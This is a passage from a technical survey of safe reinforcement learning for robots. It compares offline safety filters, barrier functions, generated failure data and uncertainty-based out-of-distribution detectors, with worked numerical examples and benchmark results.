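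A policy that outputs a single bell curve over actions can stray from the recorded ones. If half the drivers in the data swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the policy may centre the curve between the two groups and drive straight at the obstacle. FISOR uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent both groups. On the same car task, replacing the diffusion model with a bell curve raised the cost to 2.82.

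Of the seven methods compared, only FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. But the limit was above zero, and on one task FISOR's average cost was 8.9 against a limit of 10. A typical episode of that task therefore still contained several violations, although FISOR's stated aim is to have none.

### Mistaking luck for safety

*V-OCBF* learns a barrier function, which is a safety margin like the one Tabbara and Sibai used, where positive means safe. It drops the action critic and applies the expectile directly to the recorded next states. This is simpler, but a high expectile then favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action, which leads to a margin of 2 half the time and −2 otherwise. The average is 0, but with $\tau=0.9$ the estimate is 1.6, so the state looks comfortably safe even though the action leads to failure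 half the time. FISOR is less prone to this error because its action critic averages over outcomes before the expectile picks among actions.

The tests of *V-OCBF* fit this account. For a simulated car with deterministic movements, the share of safe runs rose steadily with $\tau$, from 96.5% at 0.5 to 98.3% at 0.99. On three simulated robots with speed limits, where the recordings were noisier, raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the reward on all three and led to a small amount of speeding where there had been none. With $\tau$ at 0.5, two of the robots stayed safe but earned only about an eighth of their best reward.

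The car task also gives the most direct evidence that using unrecorded actions in training reduces safety. A barrier function trained through a learned dynamics model, which can evaluate any action, kept the car safe in 94.6% of runs, while V-OCBF, trained only on recorded transitions, kept it safe in 98.3%. Both filters still needed a dynamics model to choose actions during use. When the true dynamics replaced that model, V-OCBF was safe in 99.5% of runs, so most of its remaining failures seem to come from the model rather than the barrier function.

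### Two offline methods from November 2026

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) replaces the single safety value with a series of yes-or-no classifiers. The method, MoViL, starts with all states that are not failures. The first layer keeps a state if at least an estimated 10% of the actions recorded there avoid failure for one step. Each later layer keeps it if at least that share of the actions lead to a state that the previous layer kept. Suppose a car is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, with the brakes from the earlier examples and steps of a tenth of a second. Even under full braking it hits the wall in the fourth step, so the first three layers keep its state and the fourth removes it.

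If one layer wrongly removes a state, no later layer restores it, and the states leading to it lose support too. MoViL therefore always keeps a recorded state that is followed by enough safe steps in the recording. Removing this protection raised costs and lowered rewards.

Wang and Zhang compared the learned safe regions with a numerical solution for a car steering around a round obstacle. MoViL wrongly rejected 0.62% of safe states, and FISOR wrongly rejected 5.52%. But MoViL also accepted 0.42% of unsafe states, while FISOR accepted none, so MoViL, the newer method, was more accurate partly because it was less cautious.

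When deployed, MoViL takes the action proposed by an imitation policy if that action's safety score is at least 0.99. Otherwise it generates nine small variations and takes whichever of the ten actions has the lowest predicted cost. The imitation policy was trained only on high-reward recordings within the cost limit, and its average cost on eight robot tasks was already close to the limit without any check. Part of the low cost therefore came from good training data. The check lowered the cost further but also lowered the reward somewhat.

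FOCAL, from Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, relaxes FISOR's restriction. Its policy may move away from a recorded action $a$ if the critics favour doing so, but it pays for the distance. In safe states, the action $\hat a$ minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda\,Q_r(s,\hat a)$$

and in unsafe states a penalty on estimated danger replaces the reward term. If the reward estimate changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, the training target lies within $\lambda L/2$ of the recorded action. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $L=4$, that is 0.2. The step can still cross the safety boundary. If the recorded action has a danger estimate of −0.05 and danger rises by 2 per unit, a move of 0.2 could bring it to 0.35, where anything above 0 is unsafe. FOCAL therefore generates several candidates during use,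 discards those with an estimate above 0, and samples them from a narrower range when the state is close to the boundary.

FOCAL also keeps FISOR's training signal, which is −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. These numbers make the value function very cautious. In the simplest case, each recorded action either keeps the system safe for good or leads straight to a violation. With FISOR's $\tau$ of 0.9, a state then counts as safe only if about 74% of the actions recorded there are safe, even though one safe action would be enough to avoid a violation.

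Keswani and colleagues report costs within the limit on all 26 of their tasks, and Wang and Zhang on all 17 of theirs. Both give costs as multiples of a limit, but on the 17 tasks they share the limit was 5 for FOCAL and 10 for MoViL. Converted to cost per episode, the averages are:

| Method | Reward, 8 robot tasks | Cost | Reward, 9 driving tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR, 2024 results | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
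| FISOR, rerun for the MoViL comparison | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

The gap between FOCAL and MoViL on the robot tasks may mean little, because FISOR's cost is about three times as high in one set of results as in the other. MoViL's advantage on the driving tasks is too large to dismiss for this reason. FOCAL earned no more reward than FISOR on those tasks and came closer to the limit, but it is much faster. On a walking task, 1,000 steps took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR's diffusion model.

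### Keeping the system inside the data

A filter can also treat leaving the region covered by the recorded data as the failure to prevent. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues built such a filter in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) for robots that see only camera images. They assume that every recording is safe, so the method needs no examples of failure. A related approach, covered two sections later, treats a model's uncertainty as the failure to prevent.

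Their training pushes the barrier function above zero in recorded states and below zero in artificial "unsafe" ones. To make the artificial states, they train a model to predict which actions the demonstrators would take. They draw random actions, keep those to which the model assigns low probability, and use learned dynamics to predict the state each would lead to one step later. Another loss term trains the barrier function so that the filter would have allowed the recorded actions.

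They tested the barrier-function filter in a room with a square obstacle and in a corridor with sharp turns. In the corridor, a controller that only drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time in collision with a wall, which fell to 1.6% with the filter. A simpler filter, which only checked whether the demonstrators would have been likely to take the proposed action, reduced this to 8.8% at best and changed the controller's commands far more. In the room, the controller was in collision 47% of the time without a filter, 0.3% with the barrier-function filter and 2.5% with the strictest version of the simple filter. The simple filter had the advantage of using the robot's exact state, but the disadvantage of letting the controller's original action through if none of 200 sampled actions passed its check.

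The simple filter's main weakness is that it checks only the present action. Suppose every recording of a car ends at a gate. Most cars pass the gate at 10 metres per second, and a few stop in front of it. The data then contain many examples of driving at full speed just before the gate, but none of what lies beyond it. A filter that checks a tenth of a second ahead will not reject this speed until the car is 1 metre from the gate. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so it ends up 9 metres past the gate, outside the data.

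Lyapunov density models, which Katie Kang and colleagues introduced in 2022, plan for this. They start from a density $p(s,a)$, which is high for states and actions that are common in the data, and compute

$$G(s,a)=\min\Big\{p(s,a),\ \max_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\}$$

This is the equation for a safety value function with familiarity in place of the distance to failure. $G$ is the lowest density the system will meet from now on if the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. At full speed 5 metres before the gate, $p$ might be 0.3, but $G$ is 0 because the car can no longer stop in time. At 15 metres, the car can still brake through states that appear in a few recordings, so $G$ might be 0.05. A filter that requires $G$ to be at least 0.02 would make the car brake while it can still stop in time.

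The maximum is taken over all actions, including unrecorded ones, so the method depends on the density model to give unrecorded actions a low value. Castañeda and colleagues note that most density methods ignore the long term and that this one is an exception, but that it does not extend to learned codes for camera images. Their own barrier function accounts for the future less explicitly, by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. They enforce that condition only at the training points, so they do not claim that the filter will always keep the system inside the data.

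### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses familiarity to shape what a policy learns, not to block its actions. Its method, SafeQIL, gets 40 human demonstrations of a task and the task's rewards, but no information about costs. While the policy practises, a classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations.

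In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with $\ln\phi(s)$, a penalty of 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and of 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. It also pushes the state's value down if it exceeds the value of the closest demonstrated step. If that step is worth 12 and the policy expects 30 from a shortcut through unfamiliar states, training pulls the 30 towards 12. The shortcut then looks no better than what the demonstrator did. (As printed, the formula picks the *least* similar demonstrated state, which is presumably a slip.)

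On four simulated tasks, SafeQIL's costs were 30%, 92%, 76% and 76% lower than those of an ordinary learner. Its policy was still far from safe, with average costs between 29 and 70 per episode, while the human demonstrators had none. On three of the tasks, it also earned less reward than the demonstrators.

The cap may contribute little to safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on only one task, where the average cost fell from 34 to 29 but varied much more between training runs. They conclude that the cap makes results more consistent. This is plausible, but three runs per version are too few to tell.

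### Familiar but dangerous, new but safe

FISOR and similar methods assume that the critic is accurate for actions like those in the data, and they use recorded failures to tell which of those actions are safe. In-distribution barrier functions, Lyapunov density models and SafeQIL make the stronger assumption that states like those in the data are safe.

Staying close to the data doesn't ensure safety when the data contain failures. Zhang and colleagues filled half of their dataset with random behaviour to make the failures more varied, and kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. A filter that kept a robot close to this data would lead it towards a crash. Ordinary benchmark data have a milder form of the same problem. When Zheng and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all the recordings, its average cost was between 3 and 11 times the limit in the three groups of tasks.

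Deleting the crashes from a dataset does not make every remaining state safe. A recording that stops when a car is 8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second shows no collision, but the car can no longer avoid one. Castañeda and colleagues therefore require that no recording contain a state from which failure is unavoidable, and they rely on the demonstrator to ensure this. For the corridor, they collected the data by hand. Such data can still become outdated if the dynamics change, for example when brakes wear down.

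The assumption also rules out safe behaviour that nobody recorded. If a filter had kept Srinivasan and colleagues' walking robot within its data from walking at 0.3 metres per second, the robot could not have learned to walk at 0.4. In the car test for V-OCBF, the car could start safely from 83% of the state space with an in-distribution barrier function and from 93% with V-OCBF. The in-distribution barrier function was also the cruder method that failed in Tabbara and Sibai's tests.

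Requiring more familiar states does not always make a system safer, either. Wang and Zhang varied the share of recorded actions that must lead to safety for MoViL to keep a state. For a drone flying in a circle, raising this share from 0.5% to 20% lowered both cost and reward, but at 30% the cost rose again while the reward kept falling. For a car on a similar task, raising it above 10% reduced the reward and hardly changed the cost.

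## Adding failures that the training data lacks

Adding failures is a way to fill gaps in the training data, which pessimistic training and staying close to the data leave in place. Real crashes are expensive, so most of the added failures come from a simulator or a learned model.

### Learning from simulated falls

Ju and colleagues trained their receding-horizon safety critic on a simulated four-legged robot, which can fall as often as necessary. They label each recorded step 1 if the robot stays up for the next $H$ steps and 0 if it falls. They prefer an $H$ of 25 steps, or half a second. The link between a step and a fall is less certain when the fall comes later, so they weight a fall $n$ steps ahead by $0.95^n$, which is 0.77 for five steps and 0.28 for 25.

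These labels record what happened, not the critic's own estimate for the next step, so a wrong estimate for an unrecorded action can't spread backwards through them the way it did in the braking example. The protection isn't complete, because another term in the loss does tie the estimates for consecutive steps together. However, the labels ignore everything beyond half a second. A car 8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second would be labelled "safe", although it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds even under full braking.

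Falls become rare as the policy improves, so Ju and colleagues keep them in a separate store and draw 80% of every training batch from it. This also makes the critic cautious. If 2% of all steps lead to a fall, this sampling makes a dangerous step count 196 times as much, relative to a safe one, as it would at its natural frequency. A state with a true 1% risk would then get an estimate of about 66%, ignoring the weights for later falls.

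Five copies of the critic each predict the probability of staying up, and the filter uses the average of the two lowest predictions. If the predictions are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the filter uses 0.4, while the average of all five is 0.67.

The filter already operates while the policy is learning. It allows the safety score to fall at most halfway towards a threshold of 0.5 in one step, for example from 0.9 to 0.7. If an action would lower the score further, the filter shifts the action in the direction that raises the score fastest, by just enough to stay within this limit. An extra term in the policy's loss penalises the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, so the policy learns to propose actions that need little correction. The critic trains on the filtered policy's behaviour, which it will also have to evaluate later. Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm lacked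 this match between training data and later use when only its safety policy supplied the data.

### Stronger pushes and uneven ground

During training, the robot walked on flat ground while its mass, joints and sensors were randomly varied and it was occasionally pushed. Ju and colleagues then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with pushes up to twice as strong or with large random errors added to its actions. A policy with the same varied training but no filter nearly always failed once the action errors were moderately frequent. The new filter had the highest success rates overall, ahead of an ordinary neural barrier function.

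They also compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, under the stronger pushes. The error rates cover only the last five steps of each run:

| Predictor | Ground | Unsafe runs rated safe | Safe runs rated unsafe | Average warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding-horizon critic | Flat | 8.0% | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| SafeFall | Flat | 16.8% | 1.6% | 0.24 s |
| Receding-horizon critic | Uneven | 17.6% | 6.1% | 0.50 s |
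| SafeFall | Uneven | 24.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 s |

The new critic made fewer false-safe errors and gave earlier warnings, but it also raised more false alarms. Its false-safe rate more than doubled on uneven ground, despite the stored falls and the pessimistic averaging. Training on falls on flat ground evidently prepares the critic only partly for falls on rough ground. The absolute rates may be unreliable, because Ju and colleagues also report accuracies of only 55% to 62%, which are inconsistent with error rates this low.

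A horizon of 25 steps worked better overall than horizons of 1, 10 or 50. With one step, the filter reacted too late. With 50, the labels were noisier and the critic became too cautious on unfamiliar inputs, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

The filter also has to predict how an action will change the safety score. One version of the critic scores only states, so the filter first predicts the next state with the simulator's standard physics. This prediction could be badly wrong under strong pushes on uneven ground. In one run, the predicted next state scored about 0.5 but the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1, and the filter corrected actions unnecessarily. With an error in the other direction, the filter would fail to correct actions that lead to a fall.

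The other version takes the action as an input and learns its effect from recorded steps. Those steps include the random variation in the robot's body and the pushes, so the critic does not depend on one fixed model. This version did better under pushes and on new terrain, while the state-only version did better when random action errors were frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute the latter result to the other critic taking the noisy actions directly as input.

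### Violations from a description

Many robots have no good simulator, only a fixed set of recordings in which people usually intervened before anything broke. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, studied this case by deleting every violation from 17 benchmark datasets. Data without violations can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable, such as that of the car 8 metres from the wall.

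Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, starts with a plain-language description of the safety rule. In one task, a robot pushing a box must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch any pillar. A language model turns the description into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and is instructed to make the rule somewhat stricter than the description. The program should flag all of the 100 real violations kept for this check and between 10% and 30% of the safe recorded states. The first program flagged 2% of the safe states. After feedback, the language model doubled the hazard distance to 0.6 metres, and the program flagged 40%. The final distance was 0.45 metres.

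A learned dynamics model then produces the violations. It starts from recorded states and predicts where the policy's actions, with some random variation, would lead one step later. PROCO keeps the predictions that break the strict rule and adds them to the training data of the safety value function. It labels a case unsafe if any of five versions of the dynamics model predicts an unsafe result.

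The rule is strict because the dynamics model's errors build up with every predicted step. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car 8 metres from the wall crashes in the twelfth step, so the model would have to stay accurate for twelve steps to predict the crash. If the rule labels everything within 7.5 metres of the wall as unsafe, the model only has to predict one step, because even under full braking the car is 7.0 metres from the wall after that step. But the rule also labels a car parked 7 metres from the wall as unsafe.

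The results show both effects. Xue and colleagues added PROCO to FISOR, the method that imitates recorded actions and relies on recorded failures to tell which are safe, and to two similar methods called LSPC and CAPS. A cost of 1 or less is within the limit, and rewards run from about 0 for the worst recording to 1 for the best:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
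| Imitation of the recordings | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

Costs fell sharply, but so did rewards. On six tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward of 0.03 or less, so it achieved almost nothing, although it stayed within the cost limit on five of them.

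Most of the improvement came from relabelling the recordings with the strict rule. When Xue and colleagues did only this, without the dynamics model, FISOR's cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding the generated violations lowered it further, to 0.60. Predicting five steps instead of one raised the cost to 4.41, and nearly all of the increase came from navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

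Xue and colleagues also prove that PROCO does not lower the danger estimates for recorded states. The policy's behaviour can still become less safe, because the proof covers only the estimates. On a walking task with a speed limit, PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83.

Real failures in the training data reduce the need for PROCO, but a few are not enough. With a tenth of the deleted violations restored to the data, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 when PROCO was added. With all of them restored, adding PROCO lowered the cost further but also reduced reward.

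### An adversary inside the world model

PROCO relies on random variation to find violations, which can easily miss rare ones. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train a second network to search for these rare violations.

Their main example is a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may flip over, depending on friction that the cameras can't see, so the latent world model predicts a range of possible next codes. An ordinary latent filter averages over that range. If the egg lands well 90% of the time, with a margin of 1, and flips 10% of the time, with a margin of −1, the average is 0.8 and the filter accepts the action. Seo and Bajcsy use the worst plausible prediction instead:

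$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F(z,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the current code and $\mathcal F(z,a)$ is the set of predictions that count as plausible after action $a$. An adversary network shifts the world model's prediction towards the code with the lowest margin, and the safety critic and fallback policy train on the shifted predictions. All three train together, so the adversary keeps adapting to weaknesses in the latest fallback policy.

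An unrestricted adversary could simply invent disasters. Seo and Bajcsy therefore penalise it if its prediction moves too far from the original one, measured by KL divergence, or if the resulting code looks unlike the training data. They set both thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a threshold that a new, similar recording exceeds with at most a chosen probability. (They also lower the safety margin where the world model itself is uncertain, a penalty that the next section explains.)

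They first tested the method on a simulated car whose position drifts unpredictably, because the correct answer can be calculated there:

| Training of the filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten random predictions | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Adversary | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Adversary without the familiarity check | 0.0% | 75.9% | – |

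Without the familiarity check, the adversary exploited unrealistic codes and the filter rejected three-quarters of safe states. The KL limit mattered nearly as much. Doubling it raised the false-unsafe rate to 73.3%, and halving it raised the false-safe rate to 27.1%.

In a simulated task with randomly varying friction and weight, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another. One policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with the ordinary latent filter. With the adversarially trained filter, it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. Without the familiarity check, no run succeeded with the filter, and 43% still failed. On the real arm, adversarial training reduced failures with the egg from 44% to 13%.

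The adversary can only rearrange outcomes that the world model has learned to predict. For the egg task, Seo and Bajcsy collected 900 recordings and labelled the failures frame by frame. If no egg had stuck to the spatula in those recordings, the adversary would probably never have produced a stuck egg. The thresholds for judging whether a prediction is plausible also come from ordinary recordings. Because the adversary pushes predictions away from these recordings, the plausibility judgments become less reliable where the search is most active.

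*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a hand-built simulator to train a fallback policy and a critic for competitive robot games, against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The opponent acts through the simulated dynamics, so it needs no learned check for plausible codes, but it can't cause failures that the simulator leaves out.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

The quality of a generated failure is limited by the model or description used to produce it. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators guided towards dangerous traffic scenes can produce physically implausible ones, so a critic that improves on such scenes may be no safer on a real road.

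*FailureGen* (2026) takes the movements from a robot's recorded failures and uses a world model to generate videos of the same movements in other situations. With the extra videos, a failure detector caught 33 of 36 failures instead of 28. Its average precision, which also reflects false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.51. But the method needs recorded failures to copy, and it has none for a kind of mistake that hasn't happened yet.

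Descriptions also miss some failures. For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.34, PROCO's first program flagged everything above 95% of the limit and still missed two of the 100 real violations. The robot's observations contained only its speed at the end of each step, and it had evidently gone faster in between. The language model had to widen the margin from 5% to 15%, and nobody would have noticed the problem without real violations to check against. Some rules can't be turned into a program at all, such as a rule about hot surfaces when the robot's observations contain no information about temperature.

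Someone also has to think of a hazard before it can be simulated. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) proposes generating thousands of simulated scenes for each hazard on a list, with different lighting, camera positions and human poses. If the list includes blocked sensors and failed cooling but not wet floors, none of those scenes will train the critic to detect the risk of slipping.

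## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the model's uncertainty

Nobody can list every hazard, but a robot can avoid many unlisted ones if it stays out of situations unlike those in its models' training data. To do this, it needs a score for how unfamiliar a situation is, a threshold for that score, and a way to act in time when the score exceeds the threshold.

### What the detectors measure

Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of several networks that learned from the same data but started from different random settings. Where data is plentiful, training pulls their predictions together. Elsewhere nothing does, so they tend to drift apart (unless they all fall back on the same average guess, a problem for the next section). If $M$ networks predict the next state as $\hat s^{(1)},\dots,\hat s^{(M)}$, with average $\bar s$, the score is

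$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\|^2$$

Suppose three networks predict a car's stopping distance. For hard braking, which the data contains, they predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres, and the score is 0.007. For gentle braking, which no driver tried, they predict 8, 14 and 20 metres, and the score is 24.

The networks in an ensemble can also be critics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language model sometimes planned impossible steps, such as picking up the table, and whose value estimates for those steps were sometimes too high. The variance across an ensemble of critics was about ten times as high for impossible steps as for familiar ones, so a threshold could separate the two.

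A density estimate measures how common similar inputs are in the data. The kernel version puts a small bump on every recorded state and adds up the bumps' heights at the new state, so a low total means the state is unfamiliar. With many state variables, almost every new state is far from all recorded ones, and the totals become hard to tell apart.

Reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder trained on familiar inputs rebuilds a new one. A large error suggests an unfamiliar input, but a powerful autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

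Prediction error is the difference between the predicted next state and the actual one. It is often the most informative of these scores, but it can be computed only after the robot has acted, so a filter that must judge an action beforehand has to use one of the others.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. They measured the chance that a faulty step scores higher than a fault-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kernel density reached 0.997 for a sudden shift in the sensor readings. The best detector reached only 0.70 for delayed readings, which look normal one at a time, and 0.64 for a fault that changed the effect of just one of the lander's engines. Both faults are similar to the changed dynamics described in the first section as hard to detect.

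Their follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers six simulated tasks with ten trained policies each. Averaged over four faults, prediction error scored 0.911, ensemble disagreement 0.864, an autoencoder 0.861 and kernel density 0.715. Kernel density did worst on the two robots with 27 and 45 state variables.

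Both papers compare faulty and fault-free steps at the same point in a run, because many detector scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector's measured performance on the moon lander was 0.90 without this precaution and 0.54 with it. Older results obtained without it may overstate how well detectors work.

### Late alarms and harmless novelty

A detector can recognise change well and still be of little use for safety. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then made the box larger, heavier or round, started it near the edge of the table, or set it moving. The arm dropped the box dangerously in 12 to 68 of every 100 runs, depending on the change.

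Three detectors distinguished the changed runs from the normal ones about equally well, with average scores of 0.89 to 0.90. Haider and colleagues then checked whether the alarms came in time. They replayed every run that ended in a dangerous drop and looked for the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented it. They found one for 151 of the 198 drops, on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

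The best detector, which used prediction error, raised the alarm in time for an average of 65% of the dangerous drops. The rates for the other two were 52% and 55%. These rates appear to count every drop, including the 47 that stopping could not have prevented, so late detection explains only part of the shortfall. For the heavy box, stopping could have prevented every drop, but the best rate was only 43%, because a heavy box looks like any other until the arm lifts it.

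False-positive rates were between 81% and 85%, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would complete few tasks. The detectors correctly flagged unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs were not necessarily dangerous. For instance, when the box started near the edge of the table, the arm still completed the task in 89 of 100 runs.

Haider and colleagues' detectors were separate from the policy's planning. They raised an alarm only after the situation had become unfamiliar, when stopping might not help. A filter that could predict an unfamiliar situation several steps ahead would have more time to steer away.

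### Too little data or plain chance

To steer away from uncertainty, a filter must first distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes it as mainly uncertainty about which of the many functions that fit the data is correct. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data does not remove it.

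The fried egg from the previous section lands well 90% of the time and flips 10% of the time. After thousands of recordings, a model can estimate these odds precisely and still be uncertain how the next attempt will turn out. With a spatula made of a new material, it might not be able to estimate the odds at all.

Only the new spatula is out-of-distribution. A detector that treats both cases alike can block familiar actions merely because their outcomes vary. And if the ordinary runs used to set its threshold contain much randomness, the threshold will be too high to catch unfamiliar situations that are less random.

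Disagreement between the networks' predicted averages depends on how noisy an action's outcome is as well as how unfamiliar the action is. Suppose each network has the equivalent of 100 independent recordings of each of two actions. Its estimate of an action's average outcome will typically be off by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation. The networks' estimates then scatter by about 0.1 if the standard deviation is 1, and by about 0.01 if it is 0.1. The variance between networks is therefore 100 times as high for the noisier action, although both are equally familiar.

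A single network's confidence score is no substitute for an ensemble. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* notes that such scores can appear to capture epistemic uncertainty when they do not.

### A threshold from nine runs

Conformal prediction turns a handful of ordinary runs into a threshold. Suppose a robot completes nine runs that play no part in training, and the highest uncertainty scores in the nine runs, in ascending order, are

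$$0.12,\ 0.15,\ 0.17,\ 0.18,\ 0.21,\ 0.22,\ 0.26,\ 0.31,\ 0.48$$

If a tenth run is generated in the same way as these nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.31 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 20% chance of happening. A threshold of 0.31 therefore gives at most a 20% chance of a false alarm during the run, and a threshold of 0.48 gives at most a 10% chance.

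For $N$ runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For nine runs and $\alpha=0.05$ this gives place ten, which doesn't exist, so nine runs are too few for a 5% rate. The smallest number that works is 19, and the threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly this minimum.

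The scores can have any distribution, and the detector can be any function. The calculation requires only that the new run resemble the calibration runs, and a later section covers what happens when it doesn't. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary during a task, which should help with scores that normally rise towards the end.

### The car that jumps out of danger

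In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built an uncertainty score into the safety filter. Their method, UNISafe, extends the ordinary latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which they call LatentSafe and use for comparison.

The first experiment uses a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The world model learned from images of the car, none of which show it inside the rectangle. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into the rectangle, its predicted images show the car suddenly jumping to a safe place outside. The ordinary filter learns from these predictions, so it rates driving into the rectangle as safe.

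The ordinary filter works well when its training data has good coverage. Nakamura and colleagues tested it on a similar car with 2,000 recordings of random driving, and it classified states almost as accurately as a filter that knew the car's true position.

A detector that checks only the predicted car's code would miss the jump, because that code looks familiar once the car is back in a safe place. The transition itself is unfamiliar, so UNISafe scores the current code together with the proposed action.

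Its ensemble consists of ten small networks for the car and five for the robot tasks. Each one predicts the next code as a normal distribution, with a mean for the most likely outcome and a spread for the expected randomness. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between the predicted distributions $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_K$:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big(\hat f_k\big),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$$

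$H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The left-hand term is the spread of the pooled predictions, which includes both the randomness and the disagreement. Subtracting the average spread of the individual predictions leaves mostly the disagreement.

For two networks that predict a single number, with means $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes

$$u=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}$$

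If the means are 1 apart and both networks predict a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.12. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is 0.69, close to the maximum of $\ln 2$ for two networks. The plain variance of the means is 0.25 in both cases. The score stays the same if $d$ and $\sigma$ both grow tenfold, so it removes the hundredfold difference in the example with 100 recordings.

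The networks are separate from the world model and learn from its codes after it has finished training. Seo and colleagues found this more reliable than training several copies of the world model's own transition model, and it takes less compute. But the score then measures the uncertainty of these small networks, which may differ from the world model's.

### Counting uncertainty as failure

UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction. The steps within a run depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues treat each run as one case. For the robot task on real hardware, they took 30 calibration runs and found the uncertainty that only 10% of the steps in each run exceeded. With $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold was the 28th-lowest of these 30 values.

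Taking the highest uncertainty in each run, as in the example with nine runs, would be stricter about false alarms. But the ensemble's scores are noisy, and Seo and colleagues found that a few stray peaks pushed the threshold so high that unfamiliar transitions passed. (Their later method with an adversary does use each run's highest score.)

The filter then uses a new safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

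Here $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary margin for the code $z$ (negative for a visible failure), $\epsilon$ is the threshold, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, a code with an ordinary margin of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a new margin of 0.4. If the uncertainty is 0.7, the new margin is $-0.2$, and the filter treats the transition as a failure even though nothing in the predicted image looks wrong.

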